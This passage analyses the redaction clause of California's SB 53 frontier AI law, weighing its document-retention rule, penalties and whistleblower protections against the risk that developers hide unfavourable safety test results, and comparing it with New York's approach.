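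Defenders of the clause can point to the five-year rule, which means that a company that redacts a bad test result as a "trade secret" has to keep the evidence. If the attorney general sues and obtains the full text, a judge can compare the redacted result with the company's reason for redacting it. A document with unnecessary redactions arguably doesn't comply with the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The good-faith exception applies to misleading statements and doesn't mention redactions, so a company could be liable even for an honest mistake about what was necessary. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so it should be lower for an honest mistake than for a deliberate one.

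The attorney general still has to find out which redactions to question, and employees may be the best source. SB 53 protects workers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation that they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. A worker who had read the unredacted document could report that a redacted passage contained an embarrassing test result and no trade secret. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. But these protections cover a fairly small group, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

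This reply is convincing for flagrant abuse. A company would be reckless to hide evidence of a catastrophic danger under a false label, keep the original for five years and hope that none of its safety staff complained. The reply is much weaker for minor over-redaction, such as removing a paragraph when removing a phrase would be enough. Employees are unlikely to risk their careers over that, and the attorney general would normally have to prove that the longer cut was unnecessary.

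The penalties are also small relative to developers' revenue. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer, and the biggest developers earn far more. SB 53 doesn't specify whether ten bad redactions in one report are one violation or ten. The redaction clause also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section covers only large ones.

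Developers can fairly object that a state office holding every company's unredacted security details would attract thieves. New York's earlier bill largely avoided this problem by having each company keep its document and letting the attorney general read it on request. If a law combined that access with California's list of permitted grounds for redaction, an official could check a doubtful redaction quickly, without suing.
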